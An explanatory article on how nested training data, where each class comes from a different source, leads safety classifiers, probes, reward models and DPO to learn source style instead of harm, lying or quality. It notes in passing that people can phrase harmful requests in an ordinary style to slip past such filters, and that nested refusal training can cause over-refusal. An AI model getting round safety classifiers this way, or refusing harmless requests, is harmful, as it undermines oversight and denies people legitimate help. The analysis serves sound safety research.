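# When positive and negative training examples come from different sources

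## Positive and negative examples from different sources

Many machine-learning systems learn from positive examples, which show what a developer wants the system to recognise or do, and negative examples, which show its absence or its opposite. The two groups often come from different sources. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a small filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach a chatbot. For the harmful group, they took 13,000 prompts from a collection that the AI company Anthropic gathered from red-teamers, people who deliberately try to draw bad behaviour out of a model. They list AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for comparing chat models, as the source of the 13,000 harmless training prompts. Their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.990, which means that it scores a random harmful test prompt higher than a random harmless one about 99%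 of the time.

Ahmed and colleagues' classifier may be very good at detecting harm, or only at recognizing prompts from AlpacaEval. People trying to trick a chatbot write differently from people composing test instructions, and a classifier that picked up only this difference in style could still score well. The harmless test prompts also came from AlpacaEval, so the test can't show which the classifier detects.

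The *class* of an example is the label group it belongs to, such as harmful or harmless. Its *source*, or provenance, is the dataset, model, annotator group, period or pipeline it came from. The *intended concept* is the property that the label should stand for, which for this filter is harmfulness. A *source cue* is any feature of an example that reveals its source, such as formatting, length, vocabulary or topic. A dataset has a *provenance asymmetry* when one class comes from different sources than the other. A *shortcut* is a feature other than the intended concept that predicts the label in the training data. A provenance asymmetry can turn any source cue into a shortcut.

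Counting the training examples by label and source shows how strong the asymmetry is:

| Label | Anthropic red-team prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 13,000 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 13,000 |

The problem is the two zeros, which make this a case of *nesting*. Nesting is the extreme in which each source supplies only one class, so knowing the source is enough to know the label. The opposite is *overlap*, where at least some sources supply examples of both classes. If the red-teamers had also written a few thousand harmless prompts, a classifier that merely recognised red-teamers would have misclassified those prompts, and the error would have shown up in training.

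The same problem has other names in other fields. Researchers who classify hospital notes call it "confounding by provenance". *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) defines the term formally, and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) also uses it. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) describes the nested version in classifiers of mouse skulls.

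A table like the one above shows that the source predicts the label, but not that a trained model uses the source. For that, the examples must contain source cues and the model must rely on them. Such cues are usually present. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier using a language model's internal features identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. A model that relies on source cues may still work in deployment if the cues also predict the label there. People often infer failure in deployment just from the fact that the source predicts the label, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

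### Why developers collect the classes separately

Nesting usually happens because one class is rare and developers have to search for it or create it, rather than through carelessness. Most people who talk to a chatbot want help with an email or some code, so a developer who sampled ordinary conversations would have to read a great many to find a few hundred dangerous requests. Paying red-teamers to write the requests, or having a model write them, is far cheaper. Harmless requests are already free to download from public instruction datasets.

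*SafeThinker* (2026), another safety system, also takes its harmless and harmful training examples from different sources. The harmless class has 3,000 examples from Dolly and 3,000 from OpenAssistant, two general-purpose, human-written collections. The harmful class has 4,950 queries from a set that other researchers had curated for a different kind of safety training. The developers chose the ratio between the classes carefully and added the second harmless collection for variety. But that collection is also purely harmless, so an example's source still completely determines its class.

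Convenience shapes data collection in other settings too. A developer who needs pairs of good and bad answers can easily get the good ones from a strong model and the bad ones from a weak one, while a developer who needs examples of a model lying will probably have to tell it to lie. In medicine, a hospital or research group often studies only one condition, so when data is pooled, examples of different conditions often come from different sources.

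### Two precedents from chest X-rays

Medical imaging supplied some of the clearest early evidence that models exploit such data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Here the sources overlap, but very unevenly:

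| Label | Mount Sinai | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 14,515 (34.2%) | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| No pneumonia | 27,881 | 110,767 |

Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the others. If you pick one image of each kind at random, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH 73% of the time. Pairs from the same hospital are ties and count as half, so sorting by hospital alone gives an AUC of roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images using only the hospital.

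The real network, trained on both hospitals together, scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. It scored 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. A network could learn to recognise the hospital, since one trained only for that task was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two training hospitals.

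The network was probably never as good at finding pneumonia as its score of 0.931 implied. Telling two hospitals apart raised that score but gave no advantage in Indiana. The Indiana score is about as good as the score within Mount Sinai, though it is imprecise because it rests on only 39 pneumonia cases.

Some COVID-19 datasets are examples of the nested case. Early in the pandemic there were few X-rays of the new disease, so several groups combined whatever positive images they could find with negative images from older archives. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this type. Its 408 positive images came from an online repository that had collected them from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from the same NIH archive that Zech and colleagues used. The networks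 they trained on it did very well on held-out images from these two repositories but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, in Spain.

A drop like that is suggestive but could have other causes, so DeGrave and colleagues also intervened on the images. X-rays carry small letters that mark left and right, and the two repositories used different styles of lettering. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image moved each image's prediction towards the opposite class, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. This is direct evidence that the networks used a cue to the image's source. DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks also used some genuine signs of disease, but attributed only a minority of the performance to those signs.

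They also warned that a network could use a shortcut to score well on data from a new hospital, because some cues, such as how the patient was positioned, differed between positive and negative images in Spain too. In other data, the cue leads to wrong predictions. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes a network trained to distinguish German COVID-19 images from NIH pneumonia images. Its AUC fell to 0.38 on new sources, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

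Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that the usual techniques for weakening an unwanted association do not work when the association is perfect. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, he and DeGrave advised creating overlap at the start by having every institution collect both positive and negative cases.

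### Wrong labels, unequal classes and shortcuts within one source

A provenance asymmetry is easy to confuse with other faults in a dataset, which call for other repairs.

It does not require a single wrong label. Every red-team prompt in a training set might really be harmful, and every AlpacaEval prompt harmless, and a classifier could still learn to separate the collections. DeGrave and colleagues checked a related possibility. Their Spanish images took their labels from laboratory tests, so some "positive" patients may have had nothing visible on the X-ray. They relabelled the images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the gap in performance remained. (The two faults can certainly occur together. A developer who labels a whole collection as harmful will mislabel any innocent prompt in it.)

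The problem can occur even when the classes are the same size. The table for the chatbot filter has 13,000 examples in each class and is perfectly nested. Zech and colleagues separated the two factors in an experiment with groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% in every group. In one group both hospitals had that rate, while in others one hospital had a much higher rate than the other. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. With a roughly tenfold difference, its score rose at the original hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Class imbalance cannot explain this result, because every group had the same number of sick and healthy patients.

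Shortcuts also occur within a single source. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences for all three labels, so the classes don't differ in source, and counting labels by source would not reveal a shortcut. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a model that sees only the second sentence can reach 57.7% accuracy on one such dataset, where guessing would get about a third. People asked to write a contradiction tend to use negation. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that in another of these datasets the word "never" multiplies the odds of the label "contradiction" by 2.86.

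Ravuru and Srivastava also tested which patterns in the data their models relied on, by editing a pattern out of a text while keeping the text's meaning. BERT, an older language model, relied on several cues for contradiction that RoBERTa, a closely related model, did not, although both were trained on the same data. So even when a correlation in the data is strong, a particular model may not rely on it.

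### How training methods use the two classes

An ordinary classifier gives each example a score. Training raises the score on positive examples and lowers it on negative ones, and any feature that differs between the two groups can help the classifier separate them. A guard model is a classifier of this kind that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless.

A reward model gives a score to a chatbot's answer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. If r is the score, training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the reward model learns whatever distinguishes chosen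 answers from rejected ones. If a strong model wrote all the chosen answers, that includes the strong model's habits of layout and phrasing.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. For each answer, it divides the probability assigned by the language model being trained by the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before training. The logarithm of this ratio, multiplied by a constant that controls how far the model may move from the copy, replaces the score r. Training raises the ratio for the chosen answer relative to the ratio for the rejected one. A source cue in the pairs can therefore directly affect how the model writes.

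In refusal training, the two classes are harmful and harmless prompts. The developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers, and trains the language model to imitate both, so the model has to learn when to refuse. With nested sources, the rule "refuse whatever resembles the harmful collection" fits the examples as well as "refuse harmful requests" does, and it can lead to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

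A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. Developers hope that a probe can detect information already present in the activations, such as whether a request is dangerous. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven language models, using harmless prompts from the instruction dataset Alpaca and harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval. The probes correctly classified at least 99% of held-out prompts from the same two collections. On HarmBench, a different collection of harmful prompts, they flagged between 10.5% and 30.5%.

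When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether the HarmBench prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so the prompts were not hard to judge. The probes had evidently learned something narrower than harm, perhaps the topics or phrasing of BeaverTailsEval. They may not have needed the activations at all, since classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored above 95% on most pairings of a harmless and a harmful collection. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes the same weakness in public safety datasets, where a classifier that ignores word order can often recover the labels.

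## Why a model learns the source instead of the concept

Relying on the source is often good statistics, at least on the training data. Suppose a classifier can read two features of an example: whether it shows the intended concept (c), and whether it carries a cue of the source that supplied the positives (s). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label y given both features is proportional to P(y) × P(c, s | y). Now assume that the features are independent within each class, so that among the positives, for instance, examples with the cue show the concept no more often than examples without it. Then P(c, s | y) splits into P(c | y) × P(s | y). Dividing the expression for positives by the one for negatives, and taking logarithms, gives

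log [P(y=1 | c, s) / P(y=0 | c, s)] = log [P(y=1) / P(y=0)] + log [P(c | y=1) / P(c | y=0)] + log [P(s | y=1) / P(s | y=0)]

The first term on the right is the prior, which depends only on how common positives are. The second is the evidence from the concept, and the third is the evidence from the source. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves the same rule in a form that combines two separate predictors by adding their log-odds and subtracting the prior once, because both predictors already include it. The formula treats the concept and source terms the same way, so the larger one has more influence on the prediction, even if the developer only cares about the concept.

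Suppose positives and negatives are equally common, so the prior term is zero. The concept feature appears in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, a ratio of 9. The 90% figure is below 100% because the feature a model can detect is an imperfect sign of the concept. The source cue appears in 99% of positives and 1% of negatives, a ratio of 99. When a feature is absent, its ratio inverts to 1/9 for the concept feature or 1/99 for the source cue.

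| Concept feature | Positive source's cue | Odds of positive | Probability of positive | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 9 × 99 = 891 | 99.9% | 44.6% |
| Absent | Present | 99 / 9 = 11 | 92% | 5.4% |
| Present | Absent | 9 / 99 = 1/11 | 8% | 5.4% |
| Absent | Absent | 1/891 | 0.1% | 44.6% |

An example that lacks the concept but looks as if it came from the positive source gets a 92% chance of being positive, while one that has the concept but is written in the other source's style gets 8%. These probabilities are correct for this training set. A classifier that ignored the concept and followed only the cue would make the same yes-or-no decision in all four rows. It would be right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a classifier that followed only the concept.

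The independence assumption is a simplification. Red-teamers' prompts may differ in style from other harmful prompts and also be more blatantly harmful, in which case the two terms partly count the same evidence twice. Correcting for this would change the numbers, but a cue this strong could still dominate.

### Why more data does not help under nesting

With complete nesting, no negative example carries the positive source's cue, so the denominator of the source ratio is zero. No finite evidence from the concept can outweigh that ratio.

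The chatbot filter described earlier could learn either of two rules, "harmful requests are positive" or "red-team prompts are positive". If every label is right and harm can always be recognized from the prompt, both rules predict every training label correctly. Each training example is then equally likely under both rules, so the ratio of their likelihoods stays at 1 however many examples are added. Only harmless prompts from red-teamers and harmful prompts from AlpacaEval could distinguish the rules, and the dataset contains neither.

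If harm is harder to detect than the source, more data makes the problem worse. When the concept rule is right 90% of the time, every additional thousand examples includes about a hundred that it gets wrong and none that the source rule gets wrong, so the evidence for the source rule grows with the dataset.

So when a model does learn the concept from nested data, something other than the labels must have led it to the concept instead of the source. Which one it learns depends largely on how easy the source is to detect and on how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, handles easy features.

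### How readable a source is

Language models leave strong marks on their writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each to tell which model had written an answer. Since the prompts were the same, the topic of the question could not give the writer away. The classifier was right for 97.1% of new answers, where guessing would get 20%. Sun and colleagues then altered the answers in various ways and trained new classifiers on the results:

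| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Several features of a text evidently identify its source. Word choice alone is enough (ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", Claude "according to" and "based on"), and the pattern of bold text, headings and lists is usually enough too. Translating the text into Chinese removes the original words but lowers accuracy by only about five points. Stripping the formatting to hide a source, or having one model rewrite everything, will probably leave most of the signal in place.

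Closely related models are harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguished the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It could barely tell a single model's answers apart when only the sampling settings changed. The marks also pass from one model to another. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, a classifier could tell the two copies' own answers apart 98.9% of the time.

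Images have the same problem. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network on a million pictures from each of three large, varied collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) to name the collection a picture came from. It was right on 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. So a developer who looks through two datasets and sees no obvious difference still knows little about whether a network can tell them apart.

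Liu and He tested other explanations. The network might have relied on traces of image compression, but adding noise, blurring the pictures or shrinking them to 64 by 64 pixels left accuracy between 75% and 81%. It might also have memorised individual pictures, so they split one collection at random into three pretend datasets. A network could memorise which picture belonged to which dataset, up to a point, but it did no better than chance on new pictures. They also took a network trained without any labels and put a simple classifier on top of its frozen features, which identified the correct collection 78.4% of the time. Models seem to pick up source cues while learning to represent their input, even when they aren't trained to tell sources apart.

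Some of the cues come from how people gathered the pictures. According to *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), YFCC has many outdoor scenes and social occasions because all its pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. DataComp's pictures contain the fewest different objects, possibly because its makers filtered for images resembling those in ImageNet, an older collection whose pictures mostly show a single object.

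A model may not use a cue even when the cue is easy to read from its activations. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, planted cues in film reviews and fine-tuned two small language models to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One cue was letter case, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of training examples had this cue, Llama's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, no better than chance, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The other cue was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:", that matched the review's label. A probe could easily read the prefix from the models' activations, yet Gemma still scored 84.2% on unaltered reviews. Llama relied on the prefix more. Singh used a single random seed, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain,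 but the difference between the two cues in Gemma is large.

### How an easy cue leaves little gradient for the concept

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the model's score in favour of the correct label. Gradient descent changes the model's weights in proportion to the slope of this loss. The size of the slope is 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability the model gives to the wrong label.

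At the start of training this probability is about 0.5. Suppose the model quickly learns the source cue, and the cue alone raises the probability of the correct label to 99%. The slope is now 0.01, so the example changes the weights about a fiftieth as much as it did at first. The change shrinks for all the weights, including any that might have come to detect the concept, so the model has little error left from which to learn that the concept is useful.

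*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". It describes an experiment in which the researchers brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats. A network trained on these pictures relied on brightness, which left little gradient for learning the other features.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory. Its simplest demonstration uses two classes of points on a plane, which a network can separate well only with a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting did not make it use the vertical position. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two coupled features, that strengthening the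 dominant feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

How fast a network learns each feature also matters. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use an approximation in which a very wide network learns each feature at its own fixed rate. The remaining error on a feature after training time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the feature's eigenvalue, which depends on the network and the data. If a cue's λ is ten times the concept's, the error on the concept is still at 63% of its initial value when the error on the cue has fallen to 1%. Lim and colleagues show that features shared by large groups of training examples have larger eigenvalues, and a source's house style is such a feature. They also find that these features still have a large influence on the output after training ends.

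Whether the concept can catch up later is less settled. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks classifying coloured digits learned the colour first, but the digit's shape became dominant later. But *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a small network whose intended concept is a more complicated function than the cue, the cue eventually suppresses the concept. Exceptions to the cue could help a concept recover, but a nested dataset has none. Datasets of coloured digits normally include some digits in the "wrong" colour, and these keep producing large errors for as long as the network relies on colour.

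A model may learn the shortcut even when some training examples contradict it. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a case with no statistical reason to rely on the shortcut, because another input feature gave the label perfectly. The shortcut agreed with the label in only 90% of training examples, but its values were ten times as large. The remaining 298 features were random noise. The researchers trained a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on 1,000 examples. It reached 100% accuracy on them but stayed below 40% on new data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

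The model had used the shortcut for the examples that fitted it and had memorised the noise in the others. Puli and colleagues prove why this happens. On data that a linear model can classify perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example correctly by a fixed margin. A feature with large values needs only a small weight, so using it and memorising a few exceptions can take smaller weights overall than using the feature that predicts every label correctly.

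In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They counted reliance on a shortcut as bias only when it exceeded that of the statistically best classifier. Neural networks often relied more on a more available feature than on a more predictive one, and this tendency was stronger in deeper networks. In artificial images, making the less predictive object larger was enough to produce this effect.

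Hermann and colleagues' linear models, however, showed little bias, which seems to conflict with Puli and colleagues' result. The likely reason is that the inputs to these linear models combined only the two features, so the models had no noise they could use to memorise exceptions. Real text has plenty of incidental detail that a model can use this way.

Source cues are usually both predictive of the label and easy to extract, and both properties favour learning them. When each source supplies only positive or only negative examples, a cue that identifies the source predicts the label perfectly. Formatting or a favourite phrase is also probably much easier to extract than a judgement about harm.

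### Contests between features

A set of experiments from 2026 tested which of two perfectly linked features a language model learns. The researcher who ran them worked partly through an automated research scaffold, a system of AI agents for carrying out experiments, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Each experiment used a two-by-two design, as in this example:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
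| Spanish | Training, class X | Held out |
| English | Held out | Training, class Y |

A classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose could have learned to separate the languages or to separate code from prose, since either rule fits the training data. Its answers on Spanish prose and English code showed that it had learned to separate the languages.

The full study covered 37 features. Some involved surface or style, such as capital letters, formal register or a planted nonsense word. Others were closer to what safety researchers want to detect, including lying, harmful advice and sycophancy, which here meant going along with a user's false claim. The features form 663 usable pairs. The study ran each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and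 Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that they had the right features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics.

The main experiments compared ways of training a classifier from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. These included fine-tuning the whole model to answer X or Y correctly and training a probe on the model's activations, averaged over the passage.

The researcher measured each contest by how strongly the classifier favoured one feature over the other on the held-out combinations. This was expressed as log-odds in nats (natural-logarithm units), so a lead of 5 nats means odds of about 148 to 1. The researcher then gave every feature a single strength score, such that the difference between two scores predicts the result of their contest, much as Elo ratings do for chess players.

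A single strength score for each feature predicted which of two features would win 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes, when the scores were calculated without that pair. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first almost always beat the third as well.

Leetspeak (writing "4" for "a", "3" for "e" and so on) and the choice of language were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data paired lying with an emotional tone and truthfulness with a flat one. The classifier was then given a flat-toned passage about ocean tides in which every sentence was false, including a claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. It favored the flat, truthful class by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1.

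A safety classifier trained on nested data risks learning the wrong feature. Two real collections usually differ in many features at once, and the concept the developer wants is among those a model is most likely to pass over in favor of another. Model size helped somewhat. In a model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, especially harmfulness. On an earlier set of 21 features, reward models and DPO produced much the same ranking as ordinary classifiers, so the problem does not seem to be confined to one training method.

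#### Why probes and fine-tuning differ

For probes, a feature's strength was close to a simple measurement: how far the feature moves the model's average activations. A short calculation explains why. Let switching the first feature on move the average activation by a vector a, and switching the second on move it by b. The two training classes, "both on" and "both off", then differ by a + b, and a simple probe measures how far an activation lies in that direction. A held-out passage with only the first feature on lies (a − b)/2 from the midpoint between the classes. Its score is

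(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

which is positive whenever a is longer than b. The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations more. The meaning that the developer attaches to the labels does not enter into it.

Fine-tuning was less predictable from the activations, giving planted strings and similar marks far more weight than their effect on the activations would suggest. But it was easier to steer with a prompt that named the intended feature, such as an instruction to classify passages by how many specific figures they use and ignore everything else. Such prompts shifted the fine-tuned model towards the intended feature in the large majority of cases. They barely shifted the probe, even though the instruction came before the passage in the input.

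Making the losing feature more extreme had a similarly uneven effect. It shifted fine-tuned classifiers by about 3.7 nats on average and probes by only 0.22. The classifier shift was large enough to reverse many close contests, while the probe shift changed the winner in one of the 663 probe contests.

Both methods improved when the researcher broke the nesting by adding a third combination to the training data, such as English code, labelled by the weaker feature. When tested on the fourth combination, the classifiers got it right for 69% of pairs. They generally failed when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, and most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. When the researcher instead added scattered counterexamples, their number mattered more than their share of the dataset.

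The strength score doesn't always predict which feature a model learns. In a few pairs, the result depended on which values were linked. For example, a fine-tuned model learned mood when trained on "confident and happy" against "hedged and sad", but learned confidence when trained on "confident and sad" against "hedged and happy". When two features were about equally strong, the model learned neither in around 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave the same answer to nearly everything. With six linked features instead of two, the results only partly followed the ranking, which matters because real sources differ in more than two ways.

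Nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the author worried most about the process that generated the passages, which was only spot-checked. Having delegated so many experiments to AI, the author thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was correct at around 80%. These estimates seem reasonable, since the ranking of individual features could easily shift with better data, but the general finding that models tend to learn an easy feature over a subtle one when the labels don't distinguish them agrees with the earlier work on gradients and availability.

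### When the source is a legitimate predictor

A cue worth a factor of 99 is evidence, and ignoring it sometimes makes predictions worse. In Zech and colleagues' X-ray data, patients at Mount Sinai were far more likely to have pneumonia than patients at the NIH. A network deployed in those two hospitals, with the same mix of patients, would do better by taking the hospital into account. *Gradient Starvation* notes that ignoring weaker features can protect a model from overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training.

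The condition is that source and label stay linked in deployment. The source term in the formula should use the frequencies found in deployment, but a trained classifier keeps using those from its training data. In the chatbot filter example, the public writes both the harmful and the harmless requests, so there is no reason for the red-teamers' style to be 99 times as common among the harmful ones. If that style is equally common in both, the correct ratio is 1 and the source term is zero. With the numbers from the worked example, a request that shows the concept should then get odds of 9, or a 90% probability of being harmful, but the classifier gives it only 8% if it is written in the style of the harmless training examples.

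*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* tests what happens when the link between a feature and the label changes, and whether the feature can still be useful afterwards. In one experiment with artificial data, a stable feature matched the label 75% of the time in all training and test sets. An unstable feature matched it 95% of the time in one training set and 70% in another, but only 10% in the test set. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on the unstable feature and got 9.9% of the test examples right. A method that used only the stable feature got 74.9% right.

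The best result, 89.2%, came from using both features after re-estimating how the unstable one related to the label in the test data. A cue that is wrong 90% of the time is very informative once you know to reverse its predictions. The method estimated this relationship without new labels by treating the stable feature's predictions as rough labels and correcting for their error rate.

An unstable cue can still be useful, but its link to the label has to be re-estimated in each new setting. This requires a reliable predictor, which the method finds by comparing training sets in which that link differs. A single nested dataset doesn't allow this comparison because the cue predicts the label perfectly throughout.

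Some deployments inherently break the link between an example's source and its label. A detector trained on lies that a developer scripted will be used on lies that a model produces unprompted, which lack the script's wording. A person trying to get past a filter has a strong incentive to write a harmful request in the style of an ordinary one.

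## Preference pairs whose answers come from different models

Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can't distinguish them by topic, as a classifier can when harmful and harmless prompts come from separate collections. But it can often identify which model wrote each one. If a strong model wrote every chosen answer and a weak model wrote every rejected one, the pairs are nested, meaning that an answer's source determines its label.

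### What cancels in a pair

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns comparisons between two items into a score for each. In the version that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, the probability that the chosen answer y_c beats the rejected answer y_r for a prompt x is

P(y_c beats y_r) = exp r(x, y_c) / [exp r(x, y_c) + exp r(x, y_r)] = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

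Making the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the reward-model loss introduced earlier, averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

To see which features this loss can teach, split the score into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + q(x, y) + w · m(y)

Here a(x) stands for anything the two answers share, such as the difficulty of the prompt, and q(x, y) is the quality of the answer. The mark m(y) is 1 if the answer has the strong model's style and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight that the reward model gives to that style. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

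q(x, y_c) − q(x, y_r) + w · (m(y_c) − m(y_r))

The shared part cancels, and so does the mark if both answers carry it. But in nested pairs m(y_c) − m(y_r) is always 1, so raising w lowers the loss on every pair in the dataset, even if the reward model has learned nothing about quality. In that case the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which falls from 0.69 at w = 0 to 0.007 at w = 5.

With overlap, the best weight w is finite. If the marked answer wins 80% of the time and the reward model can't detect any other difference between the answers, the best w is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the marked answer wins half the time, the best w is zero.

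DPO relies on the same cancellation. Its starting point is the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise the average reward while limiting how far the language model π moves from its frozen copy π_ref. A constant β sets the price of moving away. The best possible model for this goal is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

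r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the model being trained in place of π* gives the DPO loss, again averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

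The subtraction here doesn't cancel the traces of which model wrote each answer either, and even very faint traces can affect the loss. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen answer has 200 tokens. If training makes each of those tokens 16% more probable and leaves the rejected answer alone, the difference inside σ reaches 3 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. A slight shift towards one model's vocabulary, spread over a whole answer, can therefore remove most of the loss.

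In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed that a feature's effects nearly cancel when both answers have it equally, but not when they differ slightly. They used DPO to train a small Llama model on pairs of answers with set numbers of bold section headings. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average barely changed, to 6.1. When the chosen answer had three and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When those pairs were reversed, training lowered the average to 1.1.

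No training answer in these pairs had more than three headings, and training the model to imitate the three-heading answers lowered its average to 4.4. The DPO loss favours more headings over fewer and sets no upper limit, so the model used far more headings than any answer in its data. The same could happen with any consistent difference between two writers' habits.

### How developers collect pairs

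*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares datasets by how many models wrote the answers. The table also includes the Tülu 3 recipe, which Geng and colleagues describe.

| Dataset | Writers of the answers | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| orca_dpo_pairs | GPT-4 and Llama-13B | GPT-4's answer is always chosen |
| UltraFeedback | Four of 17 models for each prompt | An AI judge |
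| Tülu 3 preference data | A pool of models, some with over 70 billion parameters | Scores from GPT-4o |
| Chatbot Arena | A pool of 20 models | Votes by users |
| HH-RLHF | Mainly one 52-billion-parameter model | Human annotators |

The first dataset is completely nested. This kind takes the least work to make, since nobody has to compare the answers. Pools such as UltraFeedback have overlap, because a model can win on one prompt and lose on another. But the overlap may be small for the best and worst models. If GPT-4 wins nearly every comparison, its style still predicts the label well.

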